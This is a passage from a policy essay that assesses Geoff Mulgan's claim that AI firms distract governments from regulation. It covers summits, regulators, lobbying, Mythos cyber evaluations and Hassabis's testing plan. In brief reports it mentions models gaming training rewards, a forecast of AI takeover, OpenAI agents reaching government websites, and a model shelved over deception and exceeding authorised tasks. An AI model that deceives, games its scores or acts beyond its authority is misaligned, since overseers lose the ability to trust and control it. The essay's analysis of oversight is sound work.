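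The Act also required every member state to name its own authorities by August 2025. Many were late, but Denmark chose its Agency for Digital Government, and Italy divided the work between its digital and cybersecurity agencies. Mulgan may have meant that Spain had built a separate agency just for AI, while most other countries gave the job to an existing body. That is a fair point about institution-building, though his own 2023 essay allowed for new regulators to work with old ones.

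China comes closest to the strong lead agency that Mulgan describes. It set up the Cyberspace Administration in 2014, and in 2023 the administration and six other agencies jointly issued rules for generative AI. Companies whose public services could sway opinion must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. Mulgan cites China and its cheap DeepSeek models to argue that a country need not choose between regulation and advanced technology, and the example does show that the two can coexist. But the administration also censors the internet, and the 2023 rules require AI output to uphold "core socialist values", so China is a poor guide to how a regulator could earn the public trust that Mulgan wanted in 2016.

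Britain still has no general AI regulator. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) trace how successive governments asked existing regulators to deal with AI where it is used, even after admitting in 2021 that this could produce contradictory rules and overlapping mandates. Four of those regulators, for communications, competition, data protection and finance, have coordinated their work through a joint forum since 2020. The government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the development of the most powerful models as well, but had not done so by July 2025. In 2026 ministers were still struggling to agree on the scope of the rules, and by August the government had closed its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

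Ritchie and colleagues want a flexible regulator to oversee the most advanced AI development. It would cover dangers that arise before a model has any particular use, which Mulgan's matrix handles badly. Mulgan's regulators would then oversee the model's use by hospitals, banks and police forces. In Britain, the AI Security Institute currently tests advanced models but has no legal power to stop a company from releasing one.

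## The AI Safety Summits and the charge of distraction

The AI Security Institute began at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Mulgan criticised the summit that month, and by August 2026 he was calling it "a prime example" of how the AI industry distracts governments from regulating it.

### What Bletchley produced

About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended the Bletchley Park summit. Twenty-eight governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised AI's opportunities and risks and the need to work together on the safety of frontier models. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the countries also backed the scientific report that became the International AI Safety Report. Some of them and the leading companies agreed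 that governments would test new models before release, and Britain launched its institute to do this. South Korea and France would host the next summits.

None of this was binding. Participants discussed writing the companies' voluntary promises into law and presuming some models dangerous until shown to be safe, but left these stronger measures for later meetings. Presuming models dangerous would have settled the question of permission that Mulgan's essays leave open.

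The later summits didn't adopt that presumption. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable. France held an "AI Action Summit" in Paris in February 2025, and the United States and Britain refused to sign its closing statement. India followed with an "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi in February 2026.

### Mulgan's criticisms and Martin's defence

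In Global Brief in November 2023, Mulgan wrote that governments had let industry set the agenda, which he likened to asking oil companies to shape climate policy. He thought they had given up their own role because they were so anxious to keep the big firms' support. He also complained that distant doomsday risks were drawing attention away from harms that AI was already causing in credit, welfare and policing. He added that eminent scientists were standing in for experts on governance, and had issued one statement after another about what AI should do without explaining who would make it happen.

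The summit's record partly supports the complaint about distant risks. Three of its five objectives were explicitly about frontier AI, and its main practical results, a scientific report and a plan for testing, were too. But participants also said that current harms deserved the same energy and work on one kind of risk didn't rule out work on the other. Britain promised that its institute would study bias and misinformation as well as loss of control.

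Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, defended the summit in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He argued that the alternative to Bletchley was no meeting, rather than a better one. The people who built the internet never held such a conversation about security, and everyone now suffers cyberattacks as a result. Martin also credited the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, with inviting China, and expected regular summits to give officials deadlines to work towards. That expectation looks optimistic now that Britain, which hosted the first summit, has refused to sign the statement from the third, in Paris.

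Martin's view of distraction was closer to Mulgan's than his defence suggests. He recalled that governments once warned of a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, and paid less attention to the software flaws that let criminals steal data every day. He worried that hype about extinction would distract AI policymakers in the same way. But Martin thought those governments had made an honest mistake, whereas Mulgan sees the distraction over AI as a deliberate strategy.

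### The seven moves

Mulgan developed the charge in his August 2026 essay. It begins with a contradiction. To raise money, the leaders of AI companies have to say that their technology will transform the world. But if it will, private companies are hardly the right people to guide it. Mulgan thinks they have dealt with this problem through seven moves:

| Move | What the companies do | Mulgan's example |
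|---|---|---|
| Distract | Support interesting projects that have little effect, usually in place of legislation | The Bletchley summit and the institute it launched |
| Amplify | Talk about the end of humanity, which draws attention away from issues such as facial recognition and copyright | A 2015 meeting of AI pioneers in Puerto Rico, and the open letter they signed |
| Mystify | Describe AI as something magical | Sam Altman of OpenAI on "magic intelligence in the sky" |
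| Feint | Float bold policies and praise regulation in public, but lobby against it in private | Proposals for a universal basic income, or for giving the public shares in AI |
| Co-opt | Get their own people into key places and keep critics out | The "capture" of Britain's now-closed science and technology department |
| Threaten | Warn that a country that stands up to them will lose investment and fall behind | No named case, though he finds the threat plausible |
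| Block | Oppose any institution that could challenge them | Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, arguing for self-regulation |

Mulgan's examples vary in quality. He says nothing came of the Puerto Rico letter, but it mainly asked for research on making AI safe and beneficial, and Elon Musk gave $10 million for such research the same month. A better complaint is that the letter proposed no rules or institutions. In the Substack version, Mulgan adds that the organisers invited nobody with a background in designing policy or governance.

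The charge of mystification has better support. Mulgan quotes Hassabis describing AI as a tool to "solve everything". McDowell (2026) traces a version of that line to 2010, when Hassabis told venture capitalists that DeepMind would first solve intelligence and then use it "to solve everything else". That pitch closely fits Mulgan's point about raising money.

Mulgan offers hardly any detail about the capture of the British department. A stronger case appeared two weeks later in a House of Commons letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). In it, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked the AI minister about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest". The letter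 shows how close government and the AI industry are, but it doesn't show that Clifford had favoured Anthropic while he was an adviser.

A deeper problem is that the seven moves can explain almost anything a company does. Opposing a law counts as blocking, supporting one may count as a feint, and paying for safety research counts as a distraction. Mulgan's essay quotes the philosopher Karl Popper on the need to fight concrete evils, but Popper is better known for distrusting theories that no evidence could contradict.

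The companies also differ in how they describe the risk. Martin recalled that Meta came to Bletchley in force to argue that AI's dangers were fairly mild. A company can resist regulation by playing down the risk as well as by exaggerating it. O'Sullivan (2025) argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that AI company leaders present superhuman AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe, an explanation that fits some of the other companies better. On that account, their talk of doom is more a claim to authority than a distraction.

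### The lobbying figures

Mulgan writes that around 3,500 lobbyists work on AI in Washington, but he names no source. The number is believable if it covers everyone who lobbies on AI at all, including people working for hospitals, universities and groups that want stricter rules.

Mulgan's other figures suggest that the AI industry employs far fewer than 3,500 full-time lobbyists. He puts its federal lobbying budget at over $40 million for the first half of 2026, or about $11,400 for each of 3,500 lobbyists, which is too little to employ a Washington lobbyist full-time for six months. He also says that Alphabet and Meta each employ nearly 90 federal lobbyists. These figures are more useful because they describe particular companies.

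### Who warned about Mythos first

Mulgan says the safety institutes have had "little real-world impact", citing as evidence that the first warnings about Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models came from Amazon. He is wrong about Mythos. Anthropic announced an early version, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026, and itself described the model as exceptionally good at finding security flaws. The British institute then tested it independently.

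The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. In the simpler one, a model had to break into a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The harder test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average.

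The institute's simulated networks had no active defenders, so it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company. It still advised organisations to improve basic security. Willison (2026) was already discussing these findings on 14 April.

Amazon's warning came two months later and was mainly about Fable 5. *A warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, took concerns to senior US officials on Thursday 11 June, following work by the company's researchers. The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source cited in Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The export control order followed that evening. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* suggests that Amazon may not have been alone.

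So Amazon did give the warning that made a government act. It is harder to say whether Amazon had found something that the institute missed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says that the British institute, the US government and others spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards before launch, and that none found a way around them that worked broadly. Anthropic described the government's evidence as a narrow bypass that exposed a few minor flaws, all already known. Anthropic had a strong reason to play down the problem, but the government gave it no written details that would let outsiders judge.

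The institute's wider record is also better than Mulgan allows. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, that other countries' institutes use its testing software, and that ten countries have set up similar bodies. The institute has also measured how fast AI models' hacking abilities are growing. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the next models exceeded even the faster estimate.

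Mulgan's argument is stronger if "impact" means power over companies. In September 2026 the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days but had no legal power to demand it.

### Hassabis's plan

Mulgan's example of blocking rests on a proposal by Hassabis, who called in July 2026 for a new American body to test frontier models. Other writers describe the proposal quite differently. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes a "watchdog" answerable to the US government, and Ross, in *How Power Works*, calls it a "US-based regulator". But Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, calls it a self-regulatory organisation.

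Hassabis gives some support to both descriptions in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He suggests a federally overseen partnership or self-regulatory organisation, like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Industry would mostly fund the AI body, whose board would include independent experts.

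At first, companies would voluntarily submit models for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger warranted it.

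"Self-regulation" is therefore a reasonable label for part of the plan, but Mulgan uses it unfairly, since he accepts companies testing each other's models if there is a public backstop, and Hassabis proposes one. A compulsory test before release would also be stronger than anything Mulgan has clearly asked for.

There are better grounds for suspicion. Hassabis says compulsion "could quickly follow" but doesn't say who would decide that the tests were ready, so the voluntary stage might last for years. The labs would help develop the first tests. And the plan wouldn't help someone wrongly refused a loan by a bank's algorithm, because it covers only frontier models and mostly their most dangerous abilities.

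### Whether the risk is real and whether talk of it delays regulation

Mulgan's charge conflates two questions, whether AI could escape human control and whether talking about that risk delays regulation. Answering one doesn't answer the other, because companies might exploit a real danger or sincerely warn of one that doesn't exist.

Some of the gravest warnings come from people with no AI company to promote. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reported on the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November, where Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He is concerned that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the scores. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks won a Nobel Prize, said at the same event that nobody knows how to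 keep a superintelligence under control. Their independence means the forecast can't be dismissed as serving a company's interests, though it could still be wrong.

Some AI risks that seemed distant at Bletchley have also become present. A takeover is still a prediction, but the loss of control over particular agents has already happened. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, notes that OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. In late November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said there was evidence that AI had assisted an attack on the work and pensions ministry, which affects people's daily lives directly by paying welfare benefits.

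As for delay, the alarm of autumn 2026 mostly produced demands for regulation. In September more than 30 countries, most of them European, called for compulsory testing before release. They also proposed exploring a new international institution, according to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026). *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that in October the British government proposed a legal clause that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems. In November the AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations". Burnham wanted a G20 agreement in 2027, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

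The American public doesn't seem distracted either. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports polling in which 57 percent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 percent favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction.

A weaker version of Mulgan's argument still holds, because most of these demands concern frontier models. Parliaments have limited time, and Breese describes British legislators as torn between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with present harm. But to show that one crowds out the other, Mulgan would need an example of a law on, say, credit or policing that stalled because ministers were occupied with extinction risk, and he doesn't give one. The EU covered both kinds of risk in a single law. The Trump administration publicly championed deregulation for the sake of the race with China, which suggests that a government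 can neglect present harms without being distracted by warnings of catastrophe.

Even the resistance to a frontier bill in Britain had other causes. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", partly because copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer told Breese that this overstated the law, since developers who copy without permission risk being sued but don't usually commit a crime.

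### What the companies did in autumn 2026

By July 2026 Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had all said they wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In September Amodei went further and called on governments to "pace the frontier". The companies' actions that autumn are a better guide to their motives than these statements, especially where the companies gave something up.

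The clearest support for Mulgan's argument is a pledge that executives of the largest companies signed at the White House on 29 September. Görgen, a critic of the pledge, writes that it was only "morally binding", left audits to the companies' own boards and gave no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. Days later, Altman said that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI, which is an unpopular position but not an attempt to distract.

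Anthropic's conduct is harder to classify. In June, while protesting the order to suspend its models, the company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's bill, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that catastrophe was imminent, and the people evaluating models would need no licence. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

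A company that wanted no regulation at all would be unlikely to have drafted a power to block its own products. But a power that can be used only when catastrophe is imminent would rarely stop a model in time, and Mulgan could reasonably point to the gap between the public statement and the private draft.

The best evidence against him is OpenAI's decision to shelve the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) cited problems with deception and with staying within authorised tasks. Giving up a planned release is expensive, and a company that talked about such risks only to distract politicians would have had little reason to do it. Still, OpenAI chose the standard, judged the result and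 decided how to respond. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.
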